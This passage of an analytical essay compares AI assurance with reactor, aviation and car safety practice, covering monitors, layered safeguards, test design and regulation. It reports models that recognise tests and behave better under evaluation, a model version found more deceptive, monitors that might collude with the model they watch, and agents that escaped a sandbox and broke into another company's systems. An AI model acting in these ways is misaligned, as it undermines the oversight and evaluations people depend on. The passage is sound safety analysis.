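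The vetoes are valuable because one worried manager can stop a training run even if everyone else wants it. But the managers all work for the company that would lose time and money by stopping. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, which adds some independence. Sizewell B's owner, by contrast, could not load fuel until an outside regulator had approved its safety case.

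### Guarding a complicated system with a simple one

Bloomfield and Rushby have also considered how older assurance methods apply to AI. Goemans and colleagues summarise their view as a "dependability" perspective, in which simpler systems oversee and safeguard the AI functions. Engineers could check these simpler systems thoroughly, so they would need to trust the AI less. Sizewell B's wired shutdown system safeguarded the plant's software in this way.

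The approach suits some dangers much better than others. A barrier that cuts a training computer off from the internet can be fairly simple, and it works without analyzing what the model is doing. But no simple device can detect whether a long piece of code contains a hidden flaw, so developers give that job to other AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses reviewer models and investigative agents to examine what its models do. These may be useful, but they bring back the problem the simpler system was meant to avoid.

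### No specification and no type certificate

A reactor protection system has a limited set of inputs, and engineers can write down when it should act. No one can write a complete specification for a model that answers any question and uses any software its owner connects to it. Carmakers have a similar problem, because they cannot fully specify a pedestrian. SOTIF and UL 4600 describe ways to search for dangerous situations and argue about the remaining risk without a complete specification, and AI developers can use these methods too.

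Cars have another advantage, though, because engineers can list the ways a car might hurt someone. Its perception system may make countless kinds of mistake, but the car can only steer, brake and accelerate. There is no such short list for a general-purpose model. Its maker can create one by restricting the tools the model may use, but this makes the model less useful.

The legal position also resembles that of American cars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks to comply with California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI makes these assessments itself, which is closer to self-certification than to type approval. However, an AI developer has more difficulty than a carmaker in knowing when it has done enough. American carmakers certify against standards with objective tests, while Barrett and colleagues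 knew of no equivalent of DO-178C or ISO 26262 for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's December proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits and what governments would do.

### A short service record

Downer attributes much of aviation's reliability to long experience with designs that barely change, but AI models change quickly. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. thezvi recounts that, in internal tests, the newer model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. A good record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. However, the existing tests detected the problem before release, which counts in their favour.

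For an AI model, the number of uses is less of a problem than the number of weeks in use, because a popular model can build up evidence faster than any airliner could. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day. In 30 days it would have three billion, and if none of them failed, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below one in a billion conversations.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, but people can easily miss bad advice from a model or a subtle flaw in a program it writes. Most conversations are also short and ordinary, so they reveal little about long tasks in which the model has access to important systems. Developers could make better use of the record by counting those tasks separately and stating how they look for failures.

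### Models that recognise a test

If engineers simulate an accident exactly, a reactor protection system receives the same signals as it would in a real one, so it cannot respond differently. A language model might detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking document, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI advises developers to track how often their models detect tests and to set a rate at which work must stop.

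More testing of the same kind cannot settle the matter. Suppose that before any tests, an assessor thinks there is

- a 50% chance that the model is safe;
- a 45% chance that it has an ordinary fault and misbehaves once in 100 tests; and
- a 5% chance that it recognises every test, passes them all and misbehaves in use.

The model then passes 1,000 tests. An ordinary faulty model would do so with a probability of only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the assessor can practically rule that out. The chance that the model is safe becomes

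$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.99^{1000}} \approx 91\%.$$

The chance that the model recognises the tests has risen from 5% to 9%, and a million more passes would not reduce that chance. Salako and Zhao's assessor had a similar problem with shutdown software, because a long run of successes might mean that the tests were too easy.

The assessor needs evidence that does not depend on more tests. Developers can watch the model in ordinary use, where it has no test to recognise, or examine its internal activity, as OpenAI's monitors already do. Static analysis gave assessors this kind of evidence about the software at Sizewell B. Researchers understand the inside of a large network much less well than the Sizewell B analysts understood their code, so this evidence is weaker for now.

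### Harm before release

A type certificate protects passengers from an aircraft that is not ready to carry them. A similar check before an AI model's release would have done little to prevent the incident of July 2026, which did not involve a product launch. OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, but required them during development only for models at the "Critical" level. The incident happened before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical in cybersecurity.

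Cars are a closer comparison than airliners. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was a test vehicle on a public road, and California requires permits for testing as well as for commercial service. An AI regulator could likewise set separate safety conditions for training runs and tests. But a test car's surroundings are known in advance, while an agent that escapes onto the internet could reach almost any connected system.

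OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

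OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The company ran this test itself, on an event it had already studied. A separate breach in September is more persuasive because the system had to detect something new. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

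### Copies share their faults

Every copy of a model has the same weights. This is also true of the software in every A320, so the comparison holds here, and so does the warning about redundancy. For exact copies of a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the failure probability $\theta$ in Eckhardt and Lee's model is either 0 or 1, so $\theta^2 = \theta$ and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta].$$

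A second copy of a language model adds no protection against a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers, and comparing them may expose an occasional slip. Mylius's example also lists the danger that a copy monitoring another might collude with it, which is not a concern with reactor channels.

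One advantage of shared weights is that a developer running its model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy at once, whereas an airline has to take each aircraft out of service. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the weights, because other people can then keep and change their own copies.

### Practices that AI developers can use now

Special conditions do not require a finished standard, so they suit a technology that changes this fast. OpenAI has already set some for itself. For Astra, it began monitoring every complete sequence of actions and required an alignment test before wider use inside the company. The FAA's conditions for the A320 had two further strengths. The agency wrote them independently of Airbus, and it published a draft and answered objections, including those it rejected. An AI company could publish its conditions and reply to critics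 even if no law required it to.

Limits on use are also practical, because an outsider can check them without understanding the model. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live access to the internet. Robotaxi companies begin in a few districts and expand as they collect evidence, and a developer could give a new model access to more tools gradually in the same way. A change in training would be a good reason to start again from the narrower limits.

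Independent investigation is harder to carry over to AI, but it is possible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour the month after the Hugging Face incident. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash showed why this is worth doing, because it looked beyond the inattentive operator. Investigators can do the same for AI only if companies keep reliable records. OpenAI recommends storing the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, much as Regulation 157 requires a recorder in automated cars.

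Older industries also learned to distrust claims that safeguards fail independently, and AI developers will need to do the same as they add more safeguards. OpenAI organises its protections in four layers so that if one fails, the others can help. But a shared weakness could defeat all four. A reviewer should look for such weaknesses, as the NRC has required for reactor protection since 1993, before accepting any figure obtained by multiplying the layers' failure rates.
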